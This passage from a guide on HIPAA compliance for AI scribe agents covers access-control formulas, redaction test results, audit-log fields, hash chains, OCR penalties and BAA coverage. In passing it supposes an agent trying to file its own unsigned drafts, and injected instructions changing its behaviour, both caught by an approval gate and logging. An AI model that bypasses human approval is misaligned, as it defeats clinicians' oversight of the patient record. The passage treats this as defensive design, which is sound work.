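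The best arrangement for most clinics is probably a role that sets the most the agent can ever read, plus a few attributes, chiefly the patient and the expiry time, that narrow each request. Rules with dozens of attributes would be harder to test and more likely to block legitimate care.

### One request through a formula

Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi (2025), in *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare*, describe an attribute-based design for health care agents, which they call a work in progress. Its central formula is:

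```
Authorize(s, o, a)  ⟺  φ₁(Aₛ, Aₒ, a, E) ∧ φ₂(Aₛ, Aₒ, a, E) ∧ …
```

The subject *s* requests the action *a* on the object *o* (the data). *Aₛ* stands for the subject's attributes, such as role and department, and *Aₒ* for the object's, such as type and sensitivity. *E* is the environment, including the time. Each *φ* is a condition that is either true or false, and ∧ means "and". The system grants access if and only if every condition is true.

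In the paper's example, a cardiologist may read data with a sensitivity of 2 or lower between 8:00 and 18:00. Suppose the note agent requests the allergy list during a visit with Dr. Lee, a cardiologist.

| Condition | The agent's request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Role is cardiologist | Acts for Dr. Lee, a cardiologist | True |
| Sensitivity is 2 or lower | Allergy list, which the hospital rates 1 | True |
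| Action is "read" | Read | True |
| Time is between 8:00 and 18:00 | 10:30 | True |

All four conditions are true, so the system allows the request. At 19:00 the last one would be false, so the system would refuse. It would also refuse a cardiologist treating a heart attack at two in the morning, so a hospital with such a rule would need the emergency procedure that HIPAA requires.

The example has no condition about the patient, so Dr. Lee's agent could read the allergy list of anyone in the hospital. A fifth condition, that the patient in the request matches the patient in the token, would prevent this. The formula also has only one subject, but a delegated request involves a clinician and an agent. The system could evaluate the conditions once for each and grant access only if both pass.

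Even a short policy can change when someone turns it into code. Neupane and colleagues' machine-readable version of the cardiologist rule requires the data type to be "cardiac" and omits the sensitivity limit. The coded rule would deny the request for an allergy list, which the formula allows, because the list isn't cardiac data, and it would allow access to a highly sensitive cardiac record that the formula denies. A hospital should test its coded rules with requests whose correct answers it has worked out by hand.

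A component called the *policy decision agent* applies the rules. It loads the relevant policies, compares each with the request, and returns "allow" at the first match, along with obligations such as logging the access and redacting the data. If nothing matches, it returns "deny". Despite its name, the agent needs no language model, and without one, text in a chart can't change how it applies the rules. But because one match is enough, a single careless policy can expose data that every other policy protects.

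Another component sits between the system and the language model and checks the rules again when circumstances change. For an outside model, it also requires the vendor to have a valid BAA. If the patient revokes consent, it ends the session and deletes stored copies. Neupane and colleagues link that feature to HIPAA's right to revoke an authorisation, but HIPAA lets a provider use PHI for treatment without an authorisation. If a patient withdraws consent to a recording, state law might require the hospital to stop the scribe, but the withdrawal wouldn't oblige the hospital to cut off a chart summary.

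The same component limits how much PHI a session can gather. It adds up the sensitivity ratings of the items read, each from 1 to 5, and multiplies the total by the number of accesses. The example thresholds are 20 for a cardiologist and 10 for a billing clerk. If the agent reads one item at a time and each has the lowest rating, the score after *n* accesses is *n* × *n*, so the fifth access brings it to 25 and ends a cardiologist's session. No chart summariser could work under that limit. But a query for ten such items would score only 10 if it counted as one access, so the limit depends heavily on how a programmer groups the queries.

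### Results from simulated requests

Neupane and colleagues tested the policy decision agent on 200 simulated requests from several roles, including cardiologists and billing clerks. They report 99.1 percent accuracy and an average decision time of 12.3 milliseconds. At that speed, checking 300 separate reads for one summary would add less than four seconds, so delay is a poor reason to skip the checks.

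The accuracy figure is harder to interpret. 99.1 percent of 200 requests is 198.2, which can't be a count of correct decisions. The figure may be an average over several measures or runs, but the paper doesn't explain it. The paper also doesn't separate wrongful grants from wrongful refusals, which have very different consequences. A program that compares attributes with fixed rules should get every case right if the attributes and rules are correct, so any errors probably came from the attributes, the policies or the code.

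Simulated requests also leave out the difficult part of a hospital's work. The researchers chose the roles and sensitivity levels themselves, whereas a real system would have to handle outdated schedules, doctors who cover for each other, and notes that record both a sprained ankle and a history of abuse. The system ended every session that exceeded its threshold, but this shows only that it could compare a score with a limit.

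The researchers tested redaction on 500 hospital discharge summaries containing 2,350 items of PHI. The summaries came from MIMIC-IV, a public research collection from a Boston hospital. The real identifiers had already been removed, so the researchers filled the gaps with fake ones generated by Llama 3.2, a language model. They compared fixed text patterns, a BERT language model trained to recognise PHI in context, and a hybrid of both. *Precision* is the share of redacted items that really were PHI, and *recall* is the share of PHI that the system found.

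| Method | Precision | Recall | Misses implied by recall | "Residual PHI" in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 98.2% | 67.3% | About 768 | 32 |
| BERT only | 92.1% | 89.8% | About 240 | 24 |
| Hybrid | 99.4% | 97.6% | About 56 | 3 |

The hybrid clearly did best. But a recall of 97.6 percent means it missed about 56 items, or roughly one for every nine notes, while the paper lists only three as residual. The residual figures may count something narrower, or what remained after a later redaction stage. The paper doesn't define the term, so a hospital should plan for the larger number. Invented identifiers are likely to be tidier than real ones, so the hybrid may miss more in real notes, where people misspell names, use nicknames and refer to "the patient's brother, the mayor".

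### Redaction and the patient's own chart

The design redacts text before and after the language model processes it. It first masks structured identifiers such as Social Security numbers and uses BERT to find names, diagnoses and other details in context. After the model responds, it checks the output. Depending on the policy, it replaces all PHI, removes only demographic details such as names and birth dates, or turns diagnosis codes into broad categories. The user then receives the redacted version.

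Replacing patient details with placeholders would ruin a note meant for the chart. In the paper's example, "John Smith, 55, diagnosed with NSCLC in 2022" becomes "[PatientName], [Age], diagnosed with [Condition] in [Year]". NSCLC is a type of lung cancer, and without that diagnosis a language model can't draft a sensible treatment plan. In the penicillin case, "penicillin: hives" might become "penicillin: [Condition]". The next clinician would learn that something had happened but not whether it was a rash or a life-threatening reaction.

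HIPAA doesn't require such redaction for treatment. The minimum necessary standard limits data to what the purpose needs, and a treating doctor needs the diagnosis. De-identification is a separate process that takes data outside the Privacy Rule. Even its strict "safe harbor" method would leave "55", "NSCLC" and "2022" in place, because the 18 types of identifier listed in the eCFR include names, most date details and ages over 89, but not diagnoses or years.

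Redaction makes more sense for copies used outside the patient's care, such as sample notes for testing software. For the chart itself, a clinic could replace names and record numbers with random codes before sending text to the model, then restore them in the draft. The model would still receive clinical details such as a diagnosis or a reaction to penicillin. If exact visit dates remain, the coded text is still PHI, so the clinic must keep protecting it. The software also has to check that it has restored every name correctly, because mixing up a father and son could give the doctor a plausible note about the wrong patient.

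## What the audit log must record

Suppose the patient in the penicillin case reacts badly to amoxicillin, and the clinic has to find out how "no known drug allergies" got into the chart. The signed note shows a doctor's name and a time, but not whether the agent opened the allergy list, which model wrote the line, or whether the doctor changed anything before signing. Those facts belong in an *audit log*, which records who or what took each action on a patient's data, and when.

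HIPAA requires an audit log but lets the clinic decide almost all of what it records. The federal certification program for EHR software is much more specific about the log's contents, but its requirements apply only to certified software, and an agent that drafts notes does much of its work outside that software.

### How little HIPAA specifies

The Security Rule's audit-control standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in information systems that contain or use ePHI. It has no implementation specifications or list of fields, so it does not explicitly require a patient identifier or a time stamp. In its 2003 commentary on the rule, HHS left each organisation to decide how intensively to log, based on its own risk analysis.

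The words "or use" extend the standard beyond the EHR. A note agent's server holds transcripts and sends chart extracts to a language model, so it needs a log too. The EHR's log may record that the agent read the medication list at 10:31, but it cannot record what the agent did with the list afterwards.

A separate provision, 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D), requires procedures to "regularly review" records of system activity, such as audit logs. This specification is required, not addressable, but the rule doesn't define "regularly". A yearly review would be hard to defend for an agent that opens thirty charts a day for each doctor, because the agent could open thousands of wrong charts between reviews.

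The integrity standard, 164.312(c), requires policies that protect ePHI from improper alteration or destruction. Its one specification, which is addressable, calls for an electronic way to corroborate that nobody has altered or destroyed the data without authorisation. The hash that the approval gate stores at signing can do this for a note, because the clinic can later recalculate the hash from the stored text and compare the two. The log needs similar protection, because a line that links a patient to a visit is also ePHI.

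The pending Security Rule amendments would add requirements to monitor system activity in real time and retain the resulting records. For now, a clinic that wants a list of fields to log has to look outside HIPAA.

### The dispute over six years

Section 164.316 requires organisations to keep their security policies and procedures for six years from the date they were created or last in effect, whichever is later. The same rule applies to written records of any "action, activity or assessment" that the Security Rule requires organisations to document. Compliance advisers disagree about whether those records include raw log lines.

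On a broad reading of section 164.316, a clinic must keep its audit log lines for six years, because the audit-control standard requires it to record activity and a log line is a record of activity. On a narrow reading, the section covers only the clinic's own compliance work, such as its risk analysis or a signed report of its March log review. A nurse opening a chart is not compliance work, so on this reading the clinic must keep the March report for six years but may delete the underlying log lines sooner.

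The narrow reading fits the section better, since the rest of it is about policies and paperwork. But a clinic gains little by relying on it, because HHS can seek a civil penalty for up to six years after a violation, and without the old log lines the clinic may be unable to show what happened. The log also takes up little storage. At ten lines per note, thirty notes a day and 250 working days a year, each doctor adds 450,000 lines over six years, or 135 megabytes if each line is 300 bytes. Full prompts and transcripts are much larger and more sensitive, so a clinic can reasonably delete them earlier.

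### Logs, provenance, versions and disclosures

Three other records overlap with the audit log, and vendors sometimes offer one of them in its place.

| Record | What it holds | In the penicillin case |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Actions by people and software, including reads and failed attempts | The agent read the allergy list at 10:31 |
| Provenance | Who or what produced a version of a note, and from which sources | The agent wrote version 1 from the transcript and the chart |
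| Version history | The text of each version | Version 1 had "no known drug allergies"; version 2 had "penicillin: hives" |
| Accounting of disclosures | Certain releases of PHI outside the organisation, for the patient to see | Probably nothing |

Provenance moves with the note, for example in the FHIR fields described earlier, while the audit log usually stays in the system that produced it. A version history shows that the allergy line changed, but not that a receptionist opened the note without editing it. To investigate the false allergy line, the clinic would need all three records.

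The Privacy Rule gives patients a right to an *accounting of disclosures* (45 CFR 164.528). On request, a covered entity must list disclosures of the patient's PHI from the previous six years, with the date, the recipient, a brief description of the information and usually the purpose. The list omits most of what patients might want to know, including disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations (a clinic's ordinary business, such as quality checks) and all handling of PHI inside the organisation, which HIPAA calls *use*.

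The agent's chart reads are uses rather than disclosures, and the extracts it sends to the vendor's model are generally for treatment or operations. An accounting of disclosures covers neither, so a patient who asks for one would learn nothing about the AI. But if the agent reported an infection to the health department or sent a draft to a stranger by mistake, the clinic would have to include that disclosure.

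In 2009, the HITECH Act directed HHS to expand patients' right to an accounting of disclosures to cover disclosures made through an EHR for treatment, payment and operations in the previous three years. In 2011, HHS proposed going further, with an "access report" naming everyone who had opened the patient's electronic record, including the provider's own staff. Providers objected to the cost and to naming individual employees. HHS announced in 2018 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and it has not put the HITECH expansion into effect.

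The Privacy Rule amendments of November 2026 don't appear to revive it, since none of the main changes Pennic reports concerns the accounting of disclosures. The 2021 proposal behind those amendments proposed no changes to that accounting. A privacy officer can confirm this by checking the published rule for changes to section 164.528.

A clinic can still voluntarily give patients a list of the times the agent read their records. If every log entry identifies both the agent and the patient, the clinic can produce this list with one query.

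### What a certified EHR has to log

The certification criteria in 45 CFR 170.315(d) supply the detail that HIPAA lacks.

| Criterion | What the software must do |
|---|---|
| (d)(2) Auditable events and tamper-resistance | Log actions on health information by default; log when anyone turns the audit log or device encryption on or off, where the software allows that; prevent changes to the log through the software; detect alterations |
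| (d)(3) Audit reports | Let a user produce a report for a chosen period and sort it by the logged fields |
| (d)(10) Auditing actions on health information | Meet the same core duties for actions on health information, without the duties to log the status of the audit log and encryption |

Developers can certify interfaces for outside apps under the narrower (d)(10) criterion instead of (d)(2). A hospital that connects an agent through such an interface should ask which criterion applies.

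The fields come from ASTM E2147-18, a technical standard for health care audit logs that the regulation incorporates. In substance, each entry needs the date and time, the patient, the user, the type of action and the data involved. ONC says in its (d)(2) guidance that the entries must support "forensic reconstruction" of the sequence of changes to a patient's chart. If three programs modified a note within an hour, a log with the single line "note modified" would not meet that requirement.

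HIPAA's wording leaves unclear whether software can be a "user," but ONC's guidance defines the term to include a software program or service that interacts directly with the certified product. The log should therefore list the note agent under its own name. The EHR must also record changes to a user's privileges. If an administrator lets the agent file final notes on Friday and reverses the change on Monday, the log should include both events.

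When two systems keep separate logs, their clocks should agree. If the agent's clock runs two minutes fast, the combined record could show the doctor signing a draft before the agent had written it. ONC requires certified software to synchronise its clock and accepts any version of the Network Time Protocol, the usual method for setting computer clocks over a network. A clinic should require its agent to do the same.

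An agent that a clinic buys separately may have no certification. Before HTI-5, ONC had planned to extend the logging criteria to one group of AI products, software certified for "decision support interventions." According to Alabama HIMSS, a chapter of a health IT association, this software would also have to meet the access-control, audit-log and audit-report criteria from January 1, 2028. A scribe that only drafts notes might not count as decision support, and a buyer would have to check whether HTI-5 kept that date.

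### What HTI-5 did to these criteria

ONC's December 2025 proposal would have removed all thirteen privacy and security criteria from its certification program. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the audit-log and audit-report criteria for removal on the day the final rule took effect. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* called this a notable shift, because the criteria had served as a baseline check that certified products supported functions such as authentication, encryption and audit logging. According to the National Law Review, the plan didn't reflect less concern for protecting health information.

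HIPAA would still have required hospitals to keep logs, but hospitals would have had no certificate showing that the EHR could produce them.

Providers warned that after removal they would have to verify these features themselves and that developers might drop them, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026). Small and rural providers worried most because they have the least power to require such features by contract. The small clinic in the penicillin case, for example, can hardly negotiate its EHR's log format with a national vendor. Gayed reports that most commenters opposed the plan and that HHS abandoned it.

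Pennic's account agrees with Gayed's, but Gayed notes that the health news site STAT described the fourteen deleted criteria as "security, privacy and transparency requirements", which could lead a reader to think the logging rules had gone. The final rule's table of contents doesn't settle the matter, because ONC kept the proposal's heading for privacy and security criteria. On balance, the evidence suggests that the audit criteria survive. A hospital that plans to cite them in a contract should still read the amendments to section 170.315(d) in the rule itself, which GAO lists as 91 Fed. Reg. 67916.

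ONC went ahead with its cuts to AI transparency. Besides removing the model cards, it ended the requirement that developers of certified predictive tools manage the tools' risks. Pennic reports that the cuts include the certification audits of how developers monitor *model drift*, the loss of accuracy that can follow when patients or practices change. Developers also no longer have to update the published facts about each tool. Nonalgorithmic points out that no federal rule now requires developers to monitor how a predictive tool performs after installation, even if nobody at the hospital is doing so.

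If a vendor replaces its model in March and allergy errors double in April, the hospital can link the errors to the new model only if its own log records which version generated each draft.

### The penicillin note, line by line

The log below shows a simple version of the case, in which the doctor catches the error. Each line would also include the date, the patient (4471) and the visit. The four-character codes are shortened hashes.

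```
 1  10:31:02  note-agent-2 for dr-lee  READ   allergies (no entries), medications, problems, 3 notes
 2  10:52:40  note-agent-2 for dr-lee  MODEL  scribe-model 7.1, input 5f2c, output 91ab
 3  10:52:44  note-agent-2 for dr-lee  DRAFT  note 880 v1, text 91ab
 4  10:52:45  note-agent-2 for dr-lee  FILE   note 880 v1: refused, no approval
 5  12:10:08  dr-lee                   OPEN   note 880 v1
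 6  12:10:51  dr-lee                   EDIT   note 880, v1 to v2, allergy line
 7  12:11:20  dr-lee                   SIGN   note 880 v2 and 1 allergy change, c07e, fingerprint accepted
 8  12:11:22  gate                     WRITE  allergy list: penicillin, hives
 9  12:11:23  gate                     FILE   note 880 v2, matches approval c07e
10  12:11:24  gate                     CHECK  stored note identical to v2
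```

Line 1 records the result of the chart read as well as the request. The allergy list was empty, so the agent, or the model behind it, may have turned that into a statement that the patient had no allergies. If line 1 had recorded a refused request, the clinic would look for a fault in the agent's permissions instead. A log that recorded only "allergies: requested" wouldn't show whether the list was empty or the request was refused.

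Line 2 records the call to the language model. The clinic can later use the input hash to check whether a saved prompt produced this draft. The draft on line 3 has the same hash as the model's output, which shows that no other software changed the text in between.

The log should record every time the agent tries to file its own draft and the approval gate blocks it, because a failed attempt can be more informative than a successful one. A single blocked attempt may be a harmless software quirk, but two hundred in an afternoon would suggest that an update or an injected instruction has changed the agent's behaviour.

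Line 6 records the doctor's edit as a pointer to the version history, which holds the text before and after the edit. Copying both texts into the log would duplicate PHI without adding much. The signature has its own line and timestamp. The gate's last three actions show that the correction reached both places where another clinician might look.

Most of this log exists outside a typical EHR. The EHR could supply the entries for the chart read, the allergy update, the filing and perhaps the signature. The entries for the model call and the refused attempt would come from the agent's server and the gate, so the clinic needs a shared identifier, here "note 880", to link the entries.

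### How a hash chain exposes tampering

Anyone who wants to hide a mistake has a reason to edit the log. A *hash chain* makes such edits visible. For each new line, the software calculates a hash from the line and the previous line's hash:

```
h₁ = SHA256(start value, line 1)
hₙ = SHA256(hₙ₋₁, line n)
```

A toy version shows the effect. Suppose each line is a number, and the rule is to multiply the previous result by 3, add the new number and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from 0, the lines 12, 40 and 25 give 12, 76 and 59. If someone changes the 40 to 41, the results become 12, 77 and 62. The last result is now wrong even though nobody touched the last line. (This rule is far too simple for real use, because it's easy to find other numbers that give 59.)

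Suppose that after a complaint, someone at the clinic changes line 5 so that the doctor seems to have opened the draft at 12:02 instead of 12:10. The stored hash for line 5 no longer matches. The person can recalculate it, but then the hash for line 6 doesn't match, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone with full control of the log could alter an entry, recalculate every later hash, and produce a consistent forgery. The clinic therefore has to send the latest hash at short intervals to a place the log's administrators can't change, such as a separate company's server, so that a forged chain won't match the copy. Someone could still rewrite or delete entries made since the last copy, which could cover fifty minutes if the clinic sends copies hourly.

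The (d)(2) criterion requires certified software to detect changes to its log but doesn't prescribe a method, so a hash chain is one way to comply. In HIPAA's terms, the chain also helps corroborate that nobody has altered the log's ePHI. The clinic still needs a backup to restore the original line if someone changes it, and the chain can't reveal that a line was false when the software wrote it.

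### What the log leaves out

In the example, Dr. Lee signs the draft 72 seconds after opening it. Reading a 600-word note at 250 words a minute takes almost two and a half minutes, so Dr. Lee probably didn't read every word, but may have gone straight to the allergy line because the hives had come up during the visit. A longer gap would prove even less, since Dr. Lee could have opened the note and then answered the phone.

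The time a doctor spends on a note is better evidence that the doctor didn't review it than that the doctor did. A doctor who opens and signs thirty notes in thirty seconds can't have read them. Software could also record scrolling or even eye movements, but these too would show only that the text was in front of the doctor. Some doctors will also scroll without reading once they know that the clinic measures scrolling.

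The log also doesn't show whether the note is correct about the patient. It shows that Dr. Lee replaced one allergy statement with another, and it would look much the same if the agent had been right and the doctor wrong. The "dr-lee" on each line identifies an account rather than a person. The fingerprint ties the signature to a person, but anyone at the unlocked computer could have made the edit before the note was signed.

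Even so, the edits are useful in aggregate. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record which AI outputs their reviewers reverse and how long each review takes. Its example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84 percent. The reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58 percent. A clinic could similarly calculate how often its reviewers change the allergy lines in AI drafts. A low rate could mean accurate drafts or careless reviewers, and the clinic could tell which only by separately checking some notes against the recordings.

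### Prompts in the log are patient data

Engineers investigating why the model wrote "no known drug allergies" would like to see the exact prompt. The prompt may contain the transcript, the medication list and three old notes, so a log that stores whole prompts duplicates much of the chart. That log is PHI and needs the same protection as the chart, but it often sits in a general debugging tool that many more people can open. An engineer barred from the EHR could then read the same notes in the log, so the access limits on the agent would do little to protect them.

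Storing a hash in place of the prompt avoids most of this, but a hash doesn't always conceal the text. If the input is short and predictable, such as "penicillin: hives", someone can hash a few thousand likely phrases and look for a match. A *keyed hash* prevents such guessing by mixing in a secret that the log's readers don't have.

Two separate stores work better than one. The audit log keeps the ten short lines for six years. An encrypted store with few authorised readers keeps the prompts and outputs for a shorter period, perhaps ninety days unless a litigation hold applies, and has its own log of who opens them. After deleting a prompt, the clinic can use the remaining hash to check whether someone else's copy is genuine, but not to recover the text. A patient who discovers the error in month five may therefore get a full list of events but no explanation of the model's mistake.

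### Penalties for logs that nobody reviewed

OCR has repeatedly penalised organisations for failing to review system activity. None of the cases below involved a note agent, but several began with someone misusing an ordinary account, which is also the most likely problem with an agent's credentials.

In 2017, Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million to settle a case in which someone had used the login of an affiliated practice's former employee every day for a year, affecting about 80,000 people. Memorial had identified the risk in its analyses for several years but had not regularly reviewed its records of system activity. In 2024, Montefiore Medical Center in New York paid $4.75 million over an employee who stole and sold the data of more than 12,000 patients in 2013. The hospital learned of the theft from the police in 2015.

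OCR announced at least three more such cases in 2025. USR Holdings, a behavioural health company, paid $337,750 after outsiders were able to open and delete records in a database covering 2,903 people. OCR fined the eyewear company Warby Parker $1.5 million after attackers logged in to customers' accounts with passwords stolen from other websites. In both cases, the violations OCR alleged or found included a failure to review system activity regularly.

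BayCare Health System, also in Florida, paid $800,000. A patient had complained that a stranger sent her photographs of her printed records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. The login used to view the records belonged to a former non-clinical employee of a doctor's practice that had access to BayCare's records. The case was similar to Memorial's, which had been settled eight years earlier.

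OCR usually cites a failure to review logs together with other failures, such as a poor risk analysis, so the amounts don't show what an organisation would pay for that failure alone. Organisations that settle also generally don't admit liability. The cases do establish that an organisation must review its logs as well as record activity.

For a note agent, a daily program could do most of the log review. It would list filed notes without a matching signature, reads of records for patients who had no appointment, several very fast signatures in a row, and any activity by accounts that should be closed. A named person would then investigate these exceptions and write down the outcome. The clinic has to keep that written outcome for six years on either reading of section 164.316.

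## Meeting business associate duties while the system runs

When an AI agent drafts a note from a patient's visit, the transcript may pass through three companies' servers before the doctor sees the draft. HIPAA requires a contract for each of these transfers. But a contract doesn't stop a badly configured agent from sending the transcript through a feature the contract excludes, so software has to enforce some of the terms on every request.

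### Who is a business associate

eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions* defines business associates to include outside parties that handle PHI for a covered entity and subcontractors that do so for another business associate, but not the covered entity's own workforce. A company's status depends on what it does with the data, so a vendor can't avoid being a business associate by declining to sign a BAA. The company that runs the note agent can be a business associate, but the agent itself can't, because the regulation's "person" is a human being or an organisation.

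Suppose the clinic buys its scribe from a vendor that rents servers from a cloud host and sends transcripts to a model provider.

| Party | What it does with the visit | Status | Who signs a BAA with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Treats the patient and bills electronically | Covered entity | Not applicable |
| Scribe vendor | Receives the recording and produces the draft | Business associate | The clinic |
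| Cloud host | Stores the recording and the draft | Business associate, as a subcontractor | The scribe vendor |
| Model provider | Receives the transcript and generates the note's text | Business associate, as a subcontractor | The scribe vendor |

The clinic doesn't need its own BAA with the host or the model provider, and it may never see the contracts that govern them. It should at least ask the vendor which companies receive PHI and which of their products the vendor uses.

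Under cloud guidance that HHS published in October 2016, a host is a business associate even if it stores only encrypted recordings and has no key, according to Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016). HHS reasons that encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data but doesn't protect it from corruption or keep it available after a disaster. The host and its customer may divide the security work. For example, the customer might check users' identities while the host encrypts the data and protects its own administrative tools. HHS tells both to confirm the division in writing.

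### Local models, zero retention and consumer chatbots

If a hospital runs a model on its own servers and its own staff maintain it, no outside company receives the transcript, so using the model doesn't add a business associate. A firm that sold the software and never handles PHI isn't one either. The firm becomes one if its engineers log in to fix a fault, or if the software sends them crash reports that contain pieces of prompts. If the hospital rents the servers, the host is a business associate because it maintains the data. In all these cases, the hospital still has to control access to the model's server and log its activity.

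A model provider that deletes each transcript as soon as it returns a draft leaves less data to steal, but it still needs a business associate agreement (BAA). HHS exempts "conduits" such as the postal service, but the guidance quoted in Holland & Hart's *HIPAA Business Associates and the Conduit Exception* limits the exemption to transmission-only services and any temporary storage incidental to transmission. The provider doesn't qualify because it processes the transcript and creates a new text about the patient.

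The clearest violation, and the easiest to commit, is a doctor pasting the visit transcript into a free chatbot account to tidy the wording. This discloses ePHI, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) allows a covered entity to give to a business associate only after obtaining satisfactory assurances, normally in a BAA. Neither the consumer versions of ChatGPT nor ChatGPT Business comes with a BAA, according to OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026). Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* likewise excludes its individual and Team plans from BAA coverage.

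The chatbot company may not become a business associate in this case, because it arguably isn't acting on behalf of a clinic it has never heard of. Either way, the clinic has disclosed PHI without a contract and now has to assess whether it must notify the patient. HHS has penalised a similar omission. Saul Ewing's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* describes a settlement with an organisation that had stored data on more than 3,000 people with a cloud host but had no BAA.

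A clinic can block consumer chatbots on its own computers but not on a doctor's phone, so it also needs to offer an approved tool that is as easy to use. One candidate is ChatGPT for Clinicians, where OpenAI offers eligible individual clinicians a BAA. A doctor who owns a solo practice can accept that agreement for the practice. An employed doctor probably can't accept it for a hospital, because the hospital is the covered entity and has to obtain OpenAI's assurances itself.

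### Contract terms and the controls that enforce them

Two regulations list what a BAA must contain. Section 164.504(e)(2) of the Privacy Rule covers what the business associate may do with PHI and how it supports patients' rights. Section 164.314(a) of the Security Rule, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, requires the BAA to bind the business associate to that rule and adds duties concerning subcontractors and security incidents.

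| Contract term | Control while the system runs | What the control can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Use PHI only as the contract permits | Send PHI only to approved endpoints; keep training and data-sharing options off | What the vendor does with the data after receiving it |
| Protect ePHI | Separate credentials, encryption, narrow access | Whether the vendor trains its staff and secures its premises |
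| Report incidents and breaches | Automatic alerts to an address that someone monitors | Whether an incident legally counts as a breach |
| Bind subcontractors to the same terms | A list of permitted destinations | Whether each subcontractor has signed and complies |
| Support patients' access | Export of everything held on one patient | Which items belong to the designated record set |
| Incorporate amendments | A correction message to every system that stores the note | Whether a forgotten copy remains |
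| Support an accounting of disclosures | A log of releases, by patient | Whether a particular release has to be listed |
| Open books and records to HHS | None | Everything |
| Return or destroy PHI at the end | Deletion jobs and a search for leftovers | Whether the data survives in backups |

An *endpoint* here is the web address where a provider offers one function, such as transcription. A small program between the note agent and the internet can block requests to any address that isn't on a list of approved endpoints.

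HIPAA's list of terms for a BAA doesn't mention training AI models. A vendor could argue that improving its product is part of its "proper management and administration", a use that BAAs commonly allow, including Google Cloud's. That argument looks weak when the improved product goes to other customers, but the clinic can avoid the dispute with a sentence in the BAA that forbids training on its data. The sentence should also address de-identification, because a vendor with permission to remove identifiers could train on the remaining data.

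Software can then enforce part of the ban. Google Cloud tells customers with a BAA not to opt into the data-logging program of its speech-recognition service, so a daily check could raise an alarm if someone has turned it on. OpenAI's BAA covers the endpoint for fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own examples), so a clinic that hasn't approved such training should block that endpoint itself. The clinic still can't see what happens on the provider's side and has to rely on the contract and any audit reports.

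Google's BAA commits Google to sending incident notices to the email address the customer supplied. If that address belongs to someone who has left the organization, nobody reads the notice. Using a shared mailbox and sending it a test message every quarter would solve this.

A less obvious gap is the reporting of failed attempts. Google's business associate agreement serves as notice of unsuccessful attempts to access or modify data, so Google never has to report them individually. OpenAI's standard agreement from November 2024 does the same for trivial and routine attempts. These clauses make sense for the thousands of automated login attempts that every large network receives. But if a scribe vendor copies such a clause, it might not have to tell the clinic that its agent tried to file two hundred unsigned notes in an afternoon. According to Hunton, HHS's guidance leaves the detail, frequency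 and format of incident reports to the parties, so the clinic can ask for an agreement that explicitly requires reports of blocked filing attempts.

Amendments matter more for a note agent than for ordinary storage. Suppose the doctor signs an addendum that replaces "no known drug allergies" with "penicillin: hives", but the scribe vendor still holds the old note and uses past notes as background for new drafts. The false line could return at the next visit. When the clinic files an addendum, its software should send the correction to the vendor and require the vendor to confirm that it has replaced its copy.

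When an accounting of disclosures is required, the cloud provider may not know whose data it holds. Google's BAA makes the customer responsible for identifying the individuals in any PHI that Google disclosed. As the customer, the scribe vendor can do that only if its log links each request to a patient.

Proving that a note has been deleted is harder than scheduling its deletion. A clinic can create an invented patient, let the agent draft a note, order the deletion and then search for the patient's name through every interface the vendor provides. If the name turns up, the deletion failed, but even if it doesn't, a copy may still exist in a backup. The contract term requires return or destruction only where feasible, and the vendor has to keep protecting whatever it retains. Destruction probably isn't feasible for a model fine-tuned on patients' notes, since there is no simple way to delete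 one person's note from a trained model.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires the business associate to make its "internal practices, books, and records" on PHI available to HHS. No program can satisfy this term, because people must keep the documents and produce them when HHS asks. A subcontractor's signature and the judgement that an incident is a breach also require people.

### What model providers' 2026 terms cover

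The large providers' BAAs cover listed products and features, and the lists differ in ways that affect a note agent. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists the endpoints that customers may use with PHI, and Anthropic publishes tables that show each feature's coverage.

| Provider | Conditions for using PHI | Examples of what the BAA covers | Examples of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
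| OpenAI, API | A BAA, plus a "Modified Retention" setting for the account | Transcription, text generation, file storage, batches, fine-tuning | Endpoints that aren't on its list |
| Anthropic, API | A BAA, plus a HIPAA-ready organisation or zero data retention | The Messages API, with prompt caching, memory and web search | The Batch and Files APIs, code execution, data sent to outside tools |
| Google Cloud | A BAA and a product on its list | Speech-to-Text, generative AI on its agent platform | Pre-release products, unless their terms say otherwise |

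(An API is the interface through which other software uses the model, and a batch is a set of requests that the provider processes together, usually for a lower price.)

A vendor that prepares the next day's chart summaries as a nightly batch could do so under OpenAI's BAA but not under Anthropic's. If it switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, it would notice that it had to rebuild that step, because Anthropic blocks HIPAA-ready customers from using the Batch API. Outside tools are riskier because the vendor might not notice a problem. Anthropic lets those customers connect the model to other companies' servers through the Model Context Protocol, but its BAA doesn't cover the data sent there. A lookup in an outside drug database would work normally even if it sent the patient's medication list to a company without a BAA.

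Anthropic warns that a feature "can be available and still not be covered" by its business associate agreement (BAA). Coverage also doesn't mean that a feature requires human approval, so a vendor can't answer a question about its approval gate by pointing to its BAA. For example, Anthropic's BAA covers a mode of Claude Code, its programming agent, that works without asking the user's permission for each action. Anthropic lets the customer decide whether to allow this mode.

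A business associate agreement (BAA) can cover API use whether or not data is retained. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* explains that models such as Claude Fable 5 require 30-day retention, but customers may use them with PHI through a HIPAA-ready API organisation. An ordinary API organisation with zero retention is also covered but can't use those models. One organisation can't have both arrangements, so a vendor that wants both needs separate organisations and must send each request to the right one.

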